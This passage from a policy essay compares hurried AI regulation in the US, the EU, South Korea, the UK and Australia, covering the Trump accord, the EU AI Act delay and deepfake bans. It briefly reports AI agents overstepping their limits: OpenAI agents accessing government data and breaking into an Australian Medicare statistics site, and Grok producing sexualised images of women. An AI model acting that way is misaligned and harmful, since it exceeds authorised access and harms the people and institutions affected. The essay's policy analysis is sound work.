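Casper and colleagues would call all of these process measures. The measures would produce information that nobody outside the companies now has, but the auditors report to the company's own board, whereas Biden's order required companies to send safety test results to the government. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and, according to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of *Newsweek*'s coverage, praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". In principle the FTC can act against a company whose public promises deceive its customers, but it would have to investigate, and the promise would have to be specific enough to prove that the company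 broke it.

The accord's topics follow recent events. Companies are to make sure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Nextgov/FCW, a government technology news site, had reported earlier that month that OpenAI's agents had accessed data at the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and tried to hack an Education Department website. The accord also covers biological and chemical threats, which the June order had left out.

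Neither the renaming order nor the accord dealt with fake videos of candidates, although campaigns were broadcasting many AI-made advertisements and election deadlines had favoured rules on such videos in South Korea and California. The timing may still have mattered, because a new name and a photograph with six executives are easy to finish before a vote and take nothing from voters or donors. But Trump also renamed a gulf and a lake without the pressure of an election, so the deadline may not explain the renaming order.

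### Electricity bills

Of these measures, the pledge of March 2026 fits the claim about vivid harms least well. No victim or scandal prompted it. People were worried that data centres were raising their electricity bills, which is a structural harm, and the president included a response in his annual State of the Union address to Congress.

Data centres can raise other people's electricity bills by competing for a limited supply, which pushes up the price, and by needing new power lines and substations. Suppose a utility spends $100 million on these for one data centre, expecting to recover the money through the price of each unit of electricity it sells to the data centre. If the data centre uses only half the expected amount, the utility will be about $50 million short and will probably charge its other customers for it.

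Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI promised to deal with both problems. According to Power Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades*, they pledged to build, bring or buy enough new generating capacity for their data centres and to pay for the grid upgrades. They also agreed to negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, and to pay for the infrastructure whether or not they used the power.

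If the companies keep these promises, the pledge deals with the causes of the harm better than most hurried rules do, but nothing obliges them to do so. The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026) has only two operative clauses, one declaring that the pledge carries out national policy and the other recording that seven companies have accepted it. The Associated Press's *Trump says deal on data centers will lower electricity costs* (2026) noted that the deal came with few details.

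A broken pledge would also be hard to detect, because households can't tell how much of a rise in their bills comes from data centres. Bills could go up because of fuel prices even if a company kept every promise, or go down in a mild winter even if it stopped covering its share. The difficulty of tracing the cause, which makes this harm structural, therefore also protects the companies from blame.

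In July, 23 state governors and 187 utilities and data centre developers joined the ratepayer protection pledge, according to Tom's Hardware's *President Trump expands AI data center ‘ratepayer protection pledge’* (2026). The governors could matter more than the seven companies, because state regulators set most household electricity rates and can set separate, binding rates for data centres.

Politicians saw the pledge as an answer to voters. The White House's collection of reactions, *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026), quotes Senator Jon Husted, a Republican from Ohio, praising the pledge because it "solves the problem the people were worried about". A monthly bill can apparently have some of the effect of a scandal because it keeps reminding people of the problem, while rejected job applicants get no such reminder.

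### Ideology, lobbying and the limits of the office

The two presidents faced a similar danger and reacted differently, so their politics are an obvious explanation. Biden's order treats discrimination as one of the main problems with AI. Trump had already signed an order in 2025 to keep what he considered ideological bias and social agendas out of the AI models that the government uses, and another that December against state AI laws. No scandal or deadline accounts for those orders. He would presumably have left hiring bias out of the June order even with a year to write it. In the worked example of lawmakers with limited hours, this would be like valuing the structural rule at zero, so extra hours would make no difference.

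If politics alone explained Trump's choices, his dislike of regulation should also have meant no June order and no power pledge. But his supporters were divided. Shortly before the cancelled ceremony, his former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 allied figures had asked him to make testing of advanced models compulsory. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, likewise reports that much of Trump's movement favours regulating AI. Events and household bills seem to have determined which problems he took up, while his and his advisers' views determined how gently he treated them. Mass shootings influenced state legislatures in a similar way.

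The evidence for lobbying is unusually direct, because several officials described the phone calls. Lobbying explains the twelve-day delay and probably the cut from 90 days to 30, which Politico, quoted in Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026), called the industry's "latest victory". It does not explain why the scheme was voluntary, because the May draft was also voluntary and already ruled out licensing. The drafters may have ruled it out because they expected objections, in which case the calls show only the last part of the industry's influence. The industry was also not united. Executives were on their way to the ceremony, and Axios reported that technology companies broadly supported testing.

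Companies resist any rule that threatens to slow them down. The lobbying in May targeted a rule about a vivid danger, and business pressure also hurt a structural rule, California's bill on automated decisions.

A president's legal powers are especially limited on structural harms. A president cannot, by order, impose a general duty on private employers to check their hiring software for bias, and cannot set household electricity rates. Biden responded to hiring bias with guidance for federal contractors, and Trump responded to electricity costs with a pledge. Two presidents who agreed on very little both used soft measures for slow-moving harms, which suggests that the limits of the office are part of the reason. Those limits cannot explain why the June order was so mild, because Biden had found a law that let him compel developers to report, and Trump could have tried the same one.

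Under Trump, the cyber order and the power pledge both rely on companies to volunteer, although the cyber order addresses the more vivid danger. If vividness alone led to stricter treatment, the cyber order should have been tougher. Only Biden's order combines compulsory rules for vivid dangers with advice for structural ones, and the available laws can explain that difference.

The September accord may become the next test. The White House was considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). A president could perhaps act without Congress to require reports on testing, as Biden did. Requiring every company to set up an independent board committee would be harder, because company law in the United States is mostly set by the states.

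## The EU AI Act in two late-night negotiations, 2023 and 2026

A US president can sign an order alone, but most EU laws need the agreement of the elected European Parliament and the Council, where ministers from the 27 member states vote. The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts the proposal, and each body then adopts its own position. The EU's treaties let them pass the text back and forth through three readings, but they usually settle their differences in trilogues, which are negotiations that also include the Commission.

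In a trilogue, a small team from the Parliament meets officials from the country chairing the Council, and Commission staff mediate. The Parliament's team includes one or two rapporteurs, the members who steer the bill. The negotiators work from a table with a column for each institution's text and a fourth for the compromise. The Parliament and the Council then vote on the result, which they rarely change because a change would reopen the talks. Political scientists call a law passed this way at first reading an "early agreement".

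Reh, Héritier and colleagues (2013), in *The Informal Politics of Legislation*, examined all 797 files that the European Parliament and the Council decided jointly between 1999 and 2009. By the second half of that decade, 72% ended in early agreements, which are negotiated in closed talks. These were more likely when a file was complex, many people were involved or legislators had a heavy workload. Legislators also regularly used them for prominent laws. Toshkov and Rasmussen (2012), in *Time to Decide*, found that first readings took longer when they ended in an early agreement, so closed talks are not necessarily rushed. The rush comes in the last session, if the negotiators face a date they can't move.

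Kardasheva (2013), in *Package Deals in EU Legislative Politics*, adds that the two bodies often overcome disagreements by trading concessions on different points. A short, popular clause is useful to both sides in such a trade, even if neither cares more about vivid harms than structural ones. But none of these studies sorted laws by the kind of harm they address, so they can't show whether late-night bargaining favours one kind.

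### December 2023

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Parliament adopted its position in June 2023. Negotiators planned to finish on Wednesday 6 December. If they failed, the law would slip to the following year, and perhaps past the Parliament's election in June 2024, according to The Next Web's *Inside the EU’s tentative deal on world-first AI regulation* (2023). Spain, which chaired the Council and had been mediating, would also hand over the chair at the end of the month. The deadline therefore put the most pressure on people who wanted a law.

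Negotiators talked for about 20 hours without a break before they reached the hardest subjects, according to AI Business' *EU Reaches Deal on Historic AI Act*. The Council postponed a press conference, and Thierry Breton, the commissioner in charge, posted "New day, same trilogue." They reached a deal late on Friday. Breton's *The European AI Act is here!* (2023) put the final round at 37 hours. *A Deal on the EU’s AI Act*, an analysis from the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, called the three days of talks unprecedented and noted that many questions were still open, although the tired officials were smiling.

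The main disputes were about police use of live facial recognition, national security, and general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT. Because the talks were closed, outsiders have to infer what each side traded by comparing its position with the result. The table makes this comparison using Biometric Update's *EU's provisional AI Act deal limits remote biometrics use after marathon negotiation*, CEPA's *Landmark AI Deal* and a summary by the Norwegian law firm Wikborg Rein.

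| Dispute | Parliament | Governments | Deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live facial recognition in public | Full ban | Police use in some cases | Ban, except to find victims of abduction or trafficking, prevent terrorism or find suspects in serious crimes |
| Defence and national security | Strict limits | Broad exemption | Exemption, with safeguards |
| General-purpose models | Duties on their makers | France, Germany and Italy opposed to regulation | Transparency duties before a model goes on the market |

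The Parliament made concessions on surveillance and got most of what it wanted on models. The deal also banned emotion recognition at work and in schools, social scoring and some forms of predictive policing, according to *EU reaches deal on world's first comprehensive AI regulation*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Most of these harms are structural by the four checks. For example, people may never know that a camera has compared their face with a watch list.

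The exceptions for live facial recognition all concern vivid harms, such as an abducted child or a terrorist plot. Vivid harms did weaken a structural rule here, but the deadline does not explain this well, because the Commission had included very similar exceptions in its 2021 proposal. According to EPIC's *EU Lawmakers Clinch Deal on Landmark Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2023), the dispute over them had also already stalled the talks for a month. The deadline may have made the Parliament more willing to accept what governments had wanted all along.

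### What ChatGPT added

The law firm White & Case traces the rules on foundation models and generative AI to the Parliament's position of June 2023, seven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Makers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, publish a summary of their training data and have a copyright policy. Makers of the most capable models must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties apply whatever the model is used for, and no particular victim prompted them.

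This counts against the claim that public attention narrows hurried rules. The governments of the three largest EU economies also wanted the opposite result. They took up the case of European start-ups such as France's Mistral, which worried that the Act would hold them back, as IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations* described during the talks. The governments lost, although they could have threatened to stall until the deadline passed.

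The Council's position of December 2022, which officials had drafted before ChatGPT came out, included some duties on general-purpose AI. The idea already existed, as Kingdon's theory would predict, and ChatGPT made it much more urgent and much broader.

The duties on high-risk systems also survived the deadline. They had been in the draft since 2021, and the negotiators spent their last hours on other issues. So the 2023 deadline helped to pass a broad structural law, though one that left many details to be settled later. Parliament and the Council approved the text in spring 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August that year, with its duties due to start in stages.

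| Rule | Original start | Start after the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on makers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk duties for listed uses, such as hiring, credit and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
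| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on nudification apps and on AI that makes child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The duties that ChatGPT helped to create have therefore applied since 2025, while the older high-risk duties are still waiting.

### Why the Commission proposed a delay

The high-risk duties require companies to manage risks, check their data for bias, keep records and let people oversee the system. The Act leaves how accurate a system must be and how to test it for bias to voluntary harmonised standards, written by European standards bodies. A company that follows these standards is presumed to comply with the law. Without them, a company that sells hiring software would have to devise its own tests and hope that a regulator accepted them.

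By late 2025 the standards were not ready, and many countries had not chosen the authorities that would enforce the duties. On 19 November the Commission proposed that the duties for listed uses start six months after it confirmed that standards or similar tools were available, and the duties for products twelve months after. Even without that confirmation, the duties would start by December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for products. Niestadt's briefing for the Parliament does not include a ban on nudification apps among the proposal's main changes.

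The proposal itself was hasty. The Commission asked for evidence for four weeks in September and October. It carried out no separate impact assessment, saying the changes were technical, although the Parliament had urged it that September to prepare one for every legislative proposal. It estimated that the changes to the Act would save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs. Slightly more than half would come from dropping companies' duty to ensure their staff understand AI, and between €68 million and €204 million from the delay.

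The delay was also part of a wider programme to simplify EU law, which national leaders had requested. The EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service, counts ten "omnibus" packages since February 2025, on subjects from farming to defence. The Commission had included one on digital rules in its plans for 2025. In the autumn consultation, business representatives had asked for a new timetable for the high-risk duties, while NGOs and members of the public had disputed the need for one. The European Disability Forum's *EDF Briefing on the AI Omnibus* (2026) describes pressure from technology companies and diplomatic pressure as the background to the changes.

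### The Grok scandal

About five weeks after the Commission's proposal, users of Elon Musk's social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photographs that other people had posted. Grok published the results in its replies. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that it produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days. The outrage spread worldwide, and Britain and several other countries responded with their own measures.

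Few AI scandals fit the four checks as well as this one. The victims could see the images of themselves, each image had a date, and everyone knew which company's product had made it. A great many victims also came to light within days, and research on mass shootings suggests that legislators respond far more to harm concentrated in this way than to the same harm spread over a year.

The EU already had a law that could apply, the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. In January 2026 the Commission opened a formal investigation of X under it. But the law's strictest duties apply only to very large platforms, so they would not cover a small website that sells fake nudes.

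### From March to July 2026

Governments were the first to agree on a ban. In the second week of March, the Cypriot presidency of the Council circulated a text that included one, and ambassadors endorsed it on 13 March, according to MLex's *Common position on AI Act changes endorsed by EU countries* (2026). At the last minute, governments were still adding an exception to let police generate fake abuse images to infiltrate paedophile networks. The presidency said it had worked "with urgency", in a press release that EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce, republished as *Council Agrees Position to Streamline Rules on Artificial Intelligence*.

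Two committees of the Parliament adopted their own version on 18 March, by 101 votes to 9 with 8 abstentions. The full Parliament followed on 26 March, by 569 votes to 45 with 23 abstentions. Both the Parliament and the Council replaced the Commission's flexible start for the high-risk duties with fixed dates (Niestadt, 2026, *Parliament's emerging position on the Digital Omnibus on AI*). They chose the latest dates the Commission had allowed, so the duties cannot start early even if the standards are ready sooner. CCIA Europe, which represents technology companies, had asked for exactly these dates.

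The negotiators met in Brussels at 1 p.m. on Tuesday 28 April for what they had scheduled as the final session, and stopped 12 hours later without a deal. Foo (2026) reports in *EU countries, lawmakers fail to reach deal on watered-down AI rules* that the obstacle was a demand to exempt industries that already have their own product safety laws. The Parliament, supported by industry groups, wanted lighter duties for AI in products such as medical devices and toys, but most governments were reluctant. Casovan writes in *Notes from the AI Governance Center* that both sides already accepted the new dates for the high-risk duties.

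Accounts differ on how much the ban contributed to the failure. According to The Next Web's *EU and Parliament fail to agree on AI Act changes* (2026), the two sides had already agreed on it. Table.Media's *AI omnibus* (2026) lists the details of the ban, alongside industrial AI, as a main point of contention. These accounts can both be true, since negotiators may agree on a ban and still argue about which image generators it covers. The press coverage as a whole leaves little doubt that industrial AI was the bigger problem.

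After the failure, it began to look as if the August date would hold. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, complained that companies that had done their homework now faced "regulatory chaos". Her reaction suggests that even some members who had wanted strong duties did not want them to take effect by accident, without standards and after months of promises of a delay.

The next session lasted nine hours (Reuters, *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules*, 2026). The negotiators emerged with a deal at 4:39 a.m. on Thursday 7 May (Table.Media, *AI Omnibus*, 2026). They settled the dispute over products by moving only machinery out of the Act's main regime. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery law by August 2028.

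| Subject | Commission, November 2025 | Parliament, March 2026 | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties | Start when standards are ready, by December 2027 or August 2028 at the latest | Fixed start on those dates | Fixed start on those dates |
| Sexual fakes | Nothing | Ban | Ban |
| Systems in high-risk areas that their makers consider low-risk | No public registration | Simplified registration | Registration with fewer details |
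| Staff knowledge of AI | Governments and the Commission to encourage it | Companies to support it | Companies to support it, with no set level |
| Marks on AI-generated content, for existing systems | By 2 February 2027 | By 2 November 2026 | By 2 December 2026 |

Formal approval took eleven more weeks. Ambassadors approved the deal on 13 May, and Agence Europe's *EU ambassadors approve provisional agreement on AI Omnibus package* (2026) gives the schedule that followed. The Parliament's committees approved it on 2 June, the full Parliament on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The law appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July. EU laws normally enter into force 20 days after publication, which would have been 13 August, so the high-risk duties would have applied for eleven days before the delay took effect. The legislators shortened the wait to three days, so the delay took effect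 on 27 July, before the duties applied.

### Whether the ban displaced the high-risk duties

The Commission had proposed the delay before the Grok images appeared, so the ban did not cause it. If anything, the ban depended on the delay. EDRi and the organisations that signed its paper argue that legislators should have used the AI Act's own procedure for adding to its list of banned practices, which begins with a regular review by the Commission. But a review leads to a new proposal, new positions and new trilogues, which would probably have taken far longer than the few months the ban needed. The amendment was already in progress and had to pass by August, so anything attached to it would pass by then too. In Kingdon's terms, the old start date for the high-risk duties had opened a policy window, and supporters of the ban used it.

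The ban could still have helped the delay to pass. After the committee vote, Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal and one of the two rapporteurs, said he was glad of a compromise that at least the centrist parties could accept, and mentioned the ban as part of it (European Parliament, *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*). His fellow rapporteur, Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, emphasised different benefits. In the final debate she told entrepreneurs that the Parliament was "pressing the pause button on the AI Act", while McNamara said he was proud that it had "fought for the ban", according to the European Parliament. This looks like the kind of package deal Kardasheva describes, in which each partner has something to show its own supporters.

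The final vote gives a rough idea of how much the ban could have mattered at that stage. The amendment passed by 423 votes to 57, so without the ban, more than 180 of the members who voted for the amendment would have had to vote against it for it to fail. If all 174 members who abstained had also voted against it, almost 100 supporters would still have had to switch. Many of those who abstained wanted more deregulation. Piotr Müller, a Polish member, had announced that his conservative group would abstain because the amendment did not go far enough. Pisonero Hernández also reports in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* that the far-right Patriots for Europe group tried to have the deal rejected and lost by 468 votes to 135.

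The ban may have softened opposition on the left. The Greens and The Left said the EU had "yielded to blackmail" by reopening the Act, but they welcomed the ban as a significant step forward. The two groups have about 100 members, and only 57 members of the whole Parliament voted against the amendment. So at least 40 or so members of the groups most hostile to the delay abstained, stayed away or voted for it. Some may have done so because of the ban, and others because they thought the delay was now unavoidable or were content with the safeguards their side had saved.

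Nor could the ban carry the rest of the package by itself. Both sides wanted it in April, and the talks collapsed anyway.

The ban could also have displaced structural safeguards by taking up the negotiators' time, but they spent their last hours on the dispute over machinery and other products. That dispute was itself structural, because it concerned how far the Act's duties reach. EDRi argues in its paper that these duties cover worker monitoring, bias and opacity in ways that a machinery law does not. Several structural safeguards also survived the rush. The Commission had wanted to let companies skip public registration when they decided that a system in a sensitive area was not high-risk. The final law still makes them register it, although without their reasons or the countries where they sell it. Organisations such as public bodies must still assess how the high-risk systems they use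 affect people's fundamental rights, despite industry pressure to drop this requirement.

Public attention is harder to judge, because nobody seems to have measured what the public took in. AFP headlined the May agreement *European Union strikes deal to ban sexualised AI deepfakes* (2026) and put the delay below it, while Reuters led with the "watered-down" rules. The title of the Commission's announcement, which begins *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026), also mentions the ban. A reader who saw only AFP's headline could easily have missed the delay, but the two wire services together reported both the ban and the delay.

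### A ban without standards

The ban is broader than its nickname suggests. Besides apps made for the purpose, it covers any AI system that can foreseeably and repeatedly be used to make sexual fakes of identifiable people, if its provider has not taken "reasonable and adequate" measures to prevent this. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists examples such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and acting on reports of abuse. Providers must also keep up with users who find ways around the safeguards. The ban therefore reaches the design decisions of companies that make general image generators, and so addresses the wider of the two accounts people could give of a deepfake scandal. However, it covers only realistic depictions of intimate parts or sexual acts, and companies may develop the capability as long as they do not market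 it without safeguards.

The ban carries the highest penalties in the Act. A company that breaks it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Companies had a little over four months to comply after the law entered into force.

Without a harmonised standard, providers of image generators must decide for themselves which safeguards are "reasonable and adequate", much as providers of hiring software would have had to decide how to test for bias. Legislators accepted that uncertainty for image generators but treated it as a reason to delay the rules for hiring software by 16 months, which makes the official reason for the delay look weaker.

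An official can check whether a generator produces fake nudes by trying it, and nobody has a legitimate need for the forbidden output. Hiring software has lawful uses, and testing it for bias requires deciding how large a difference between groups is too large. Some high-risk systems also need approval from an outside body before they can be sold, which companies cannot get until that body exists. So part of the gap comes from how quickly each remedy can be applied rather than from vividness.

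The duties on general-purpose models are structural, and they still started on time. Independent experts worked with companies and other groups to write a code of practice that companies could rely on. They wrote it in less than a year, and the Commission published it three weeks before the duties began. The standards for high-risk systems cover many more products, and the standards bodies decide by consensus, which is slow. But the code shows that supporting documents for a structural rule can be ready before the rule takes effect.

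Most critics of the delay accept that the standards were late but dispute the remedy. EDRi argues in its paper that timely guidance, properly funded authorities and usable compliance tools would have given companies more certainty than a postponement. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, objected that the amendments went far beyond targeted changes. On the other side, SMEunited, which represents small businesses, considered it essential to have standards and practical guidance before the duties began, and telecoms companies wanted a full year to prepare once the standards were in place. The EU's data protection authorities backed the general aim of easing the Act's introduction but opposed removing the registration duty. In *Omnibus agreement*, lawyers at Linklaters welcomed the delay and thought the simplifications modest.

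Reopening the law also threatened the standards work the delay was meant to protect. In April, Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs the development of the AI standards, hoped the high-risk rules would not change structurally, because that would invalidate some of the foundations his colleagues had worked on for years. The final deal left most of the structure alone but changed the definition of a safety component, which helps decide when AI in a product counts as high-risk. The definition now excludes AI that only assists users or improves performance, unless a failure would endanger people or property.

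The exemption for systems already on the market could last well beyond the new dates. A company that lawfully puts a single unit of a high-risk system on the market before the new date can go on selling the same model without meeting the duties until it significantly changes the design. EDRi argues in its paper that this encourages companies to launch early. Software makers update their products often, so many hiring tools will probably lose the exemption within a few years, but a maker can leave a profitable system unchanged.

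The new dates are fixed, and the amendment calls for the Commission to have the supporting tools ready "in due time". If they are not ready, only another amendment can postpone the duties again. Companies now know that such an amendment can pass within about eight months, and EDRi warns in its paper that the period before a law applies has become a second chance to fight it. Supporters of the duties also know the date, but a scandal about biased hiring software is much less likely to break in the months before December 2027 than another one about fake images.

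## Sexual deepfake scandals and AI laws in four countries

The EU's 2026 amendment both banned nudification apps and delayed general AI rules. South Korea, the United Kingdom, Australia and the United States dealt with the two subjects separately, which makes it easier to see whether one hindered the other. All four had scandals over fake nude images and passed laws against them between 2024 and 2026. If a quick law on a vivid harm displaces general AI law, the general law should have stalled in all four. It stalled in three, but South Korea passed a general AI law three months after its deepfake law.

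| Country | Law on sexual deepfakes | What it does | General AI law |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Passed 26 September 2024 | Up to 7 years in prison for making them, up to 3 for possessing or watching them | Passed 26 December 2024, in force since January 2026 |
| United Kingdom | Offence of creating them passed June 2025, in force February 2026; ban on nudification tools passed April 2026 | Punishes people who make or request fakes and people who make or supply the tools; sets a 48-hour limit for removing intimate images | Promised July 2024, postponed in 2025 |
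| Australia | Passed August 2024 | Up to 6 years for sharing them, 7 if the sharer also made them | Proposed September 2024, dropped December 2025; new standards planned for 2027 |
| United States | Take It Down Act, signed 19 May 2025 | Up to 2 years for publishing fakes of adults, 3 for fakes of children; platforms must remove reported images within 48 hours | None at federal level |

### South Korea

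In August 2024, South Koreans learned that members of group chats on the messaging app Telegram were sharing fake nudes of women and girls they knew. Many of the chats focused on particular schools. In the first eight months of that year, 781 victims asked a support centre for help, 288 of them minors, according to The Star's *When adults too need protection* (2024). Police had arrested 387 people by late September.

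South Korean law already allowed up to five years in prison for making sexual deepfakes in order to distribute them (CBS News). On 26 September the National Assembly voted 241 to 0, with 8 abstentions, to make it a crime to possess, buy or watch them too (Asia Business Daily, *Possession or Viewing of Deepfake Sexual Exploitation Material Punishable by Imprisonment*). It also raised the maximum sentence for making them to seven years, whether or not the maker intended to distribute them (China Daily, 2024). The Assembly could act within about a month because it only had to amend an existing criminal statute.

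Members also voted on 14 November to let police go undercover to investigate online sexual crimes against adults, as they already could for crimes against children. Twelve days later the Assembly's science committee unanimously approved a general AI bill, according to the law firm Yulchon. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law the following week, and the Assembly impeached him on 14 December. Lawmakers still passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December, with 260 of 264 in favour, according to IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act puts another AI governance regulation* (2025). The next day they impeached the acting president as well.

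The technical bill survived those weeks, which suggests the Assembly could attend to more than one dramatic event at a time. It most likely survived because a specialist committee had finished the difficult work before martial law, so the full Assembly only had to vote.

The Act does cover structural harms. Companies that use "high-impact" AI, in areas such as health care, loans and hiring, must manage its risks and keep a person in charge of it. Makers of generative AI must tell people that its output comes from a machine. But much of the Act promotes the AI industry, including through support for research, data infrastructure and small firms (OECD, 2026). The largest fine is 30 million won, about $22,600, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year. A person who watches a sexual deepfake risks the same fine or three years in prison.

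So the general law passed in a weaker form than the law on the vivid harm, but the scandal is unlikely to be the reason. An earlier version, which a subcommittee approved in February 2023, already followed the principle of allowing new AI products first and regulating them afterwards, and civil society groups had criticised it for that.

### The United Kingdom

In its manifesto for the July 2024 election, the Labour Party promised in one sentence to regulate the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models and to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes. The party won a large majority. By the spring of 2026 it had kept only the promise on deepfakes.

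The government never published a draft of its AI bill. Ministers reportedly put it off early in 2025 because they did not want to be out of step with the new Trump administration. That summer they postponed it again, for at least a year, and talked of a broader bill that would also cover copyright. None of their explanations involved deepfakes, and Parliament had not yet finished legislating for the deepfake offence at the first delay.

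The offence was also slow to take effect. It became law on 19 June 2025 as part of the Data (Use and Access) Act, which is mostly about other things, but it did not apply until 6 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Data Use and Access Act including new intimate image related offences*. Campaigners accused the government of delaying. The scandal over Grok finally prompted ministers to act, as the law firm Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026) explains. A law against a vivid harm can evidently have no effect for months if no date forces the government to act and the subject is out of the news.

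The Data Act also loosened the limits on decisions that software makes about people without human involvement. That change was in the government's bill from the start, and members of the House of Lords added the deepfake offence later, though a critic could cite the Act for banning a vivid harm while relaxing a protection against a structural one. A dispute over whether AI companies must disclose the copyrighted work they train on held the bill up for weeks. This question is also structural, and it took far more of Parliament's time than the deepfakes did.

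The ban on nudification tools also began before the Grok scandal. The government announced it in December 2025 in its strategy on violence against women, and Baroness Bertin, a Conservative peer who had led an official review of pornography, tabled an amendment. *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026) cites both as the origin of the government's own clause, which reached the Lords in February. The clause became law on 29 April in the Crime and Policing Act, which also covers antisocial behaviour, serious violence and police powers. According to Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* (2026), individuals can be criminally liable if a service fails to take intimate images down within 48 hours.

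The Grok scandal led British ministers to promise a rule for chatbots in general. They said they would bring chatbots within the Online Safety Act, Britain's law on internet platforms, according to a UK government press release. The duties on chatbots under that law would cover other kinds of illegal content as well as sexual deepfakes.

### Australia's guardrails

Australia's Parliament made it a crime to share sexual deepfakes in August 2024. Two weeks later the industry minister, Ed Husic, proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" for AI in high-risk settings, including testing, record-keeping, human oversight and a way for people to challenge decisions. The deepfake law didn't stop the government from starting work on general rules.

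Those rules lost support during 2025. Husic left the cabinet after the May election, and in August the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, recommended a pause, arguing that ministers should first find out where existing laws fell short. The National AI Plan of December 2025 dropped the mandatory guardrails. According to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026), Australia had mainly relied on laws not specific to AI and on voluntary guidance, and the plan kept that approach.

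The nearest thing to displacement in these four countries appears in the Australian government's account of its plan. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe* cites the criminal law on deepfakes as an example of how the government already handles AI risks, then mentions reforms on algorithmic bias as still under consideration. In the carbon tax experiments, a small remedy reduced support for a large one when people thought both addressed the same problem, and listing deepfakes and bias together under "AI risks" encourages people to mistake them for one problem. But officials who had already decided against new rules would naturally list existing laws, so the passage shows how a government can use a narrow law to defend inaction, not that the law caused the inaction.

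As with the bias reforms, the government had promised further limits on "nudify" apps but was still considering them. It made that promise in September 2025, three months earlier.

### The Medicare breach

Australia changed course in July 2026. In *AI in Australia's interests*, a speech at the University of Sydney, Prime Minister Albanese announced mandatory national standards, with a bill due early in 2027. He was most specific about electricity, water and copyright. Large data centres would have to pay for their own new power supply, and no company could train AI on Australian books, music or news without the artist's control. He added that it was "not our goal to try and legislate for every possible eventuality or risk."

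Ministers followed this up days later with *AI Consumer safety priorities* (Rowland, Wells and colleagues). Fraser, a technology law researcher, says it covers a digital duty of care, a second round of privacy reform, AI in the workplace, prices that companies set by monitoring customers, and a framework for automated government decisions. Nearly all of these address structural harms, and no scandal had forced ministers to name them.

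Australia then learned of a vivid case, in which an OpenAI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, had broken into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The break-in happened on 18 June. OpenAI says it learned of it in August, and it told the government in September. The company's agents had breached at least four Australian government sites, including this one, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). OpenAI said no private information was compromised.

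On 10 November Albanese announced an AI safety regulator. The standards would now require companies with the most advanced models to apply security controls at every stage of development, manage serious risks, and rapidly notify the government when a model acts against its developer's intentions, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of an official review. One is to consider a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model they developed from doing harm, as Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports.

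Albanese called the direct consequences minor, and the inquiry agreed. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department (PM&C), called the breach a "galvanising opportunity" to prepare for something worse. By the four checks, the breach was a vivid event that did unusually little harm. It had a date and a culprit, but it is hard to name anybody who suffered. It mattered because of what it suggested about future incidents, and Anthropic's Mythos model prompted an American executive order for the same reason.

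Comparing July with November shows what the breach added to an existing plan. In July, ministers gave details about data centres and copyright in their media release on the standards. On safety, they only mentioned compliance requirements and promised to set out their consumer priorities in the coming weeks. By November the plan included a safety regulator and fines. Everything the breach added concerns the kind of danger it revealed. The November announcement neither strengthened nor withdrew the promises on workplaces, privacy or automated decisions.

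The government is at least aware of the danger. Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, said in a speech that good policy deals with everyday and frontier risks together "without letting either one crowd out the other." His department will have trouble staffing both. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, has already asked where the government will find people able to test the models.

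### The Take It Down Act

In October 2023 a classmate of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas, used AI to make fake nudes of her and shared them on Snapchat. Her family spent about nine months trying to have them removed, and succeeded only after the office of Senator Ted Cruz contacted the company. Cruz and the Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar introduced the Take It Down Act in June 2024. The act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of a person without consent, including AI fakes, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove an image after the victim reports it. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal duty, which has applied since 19 May 2026.

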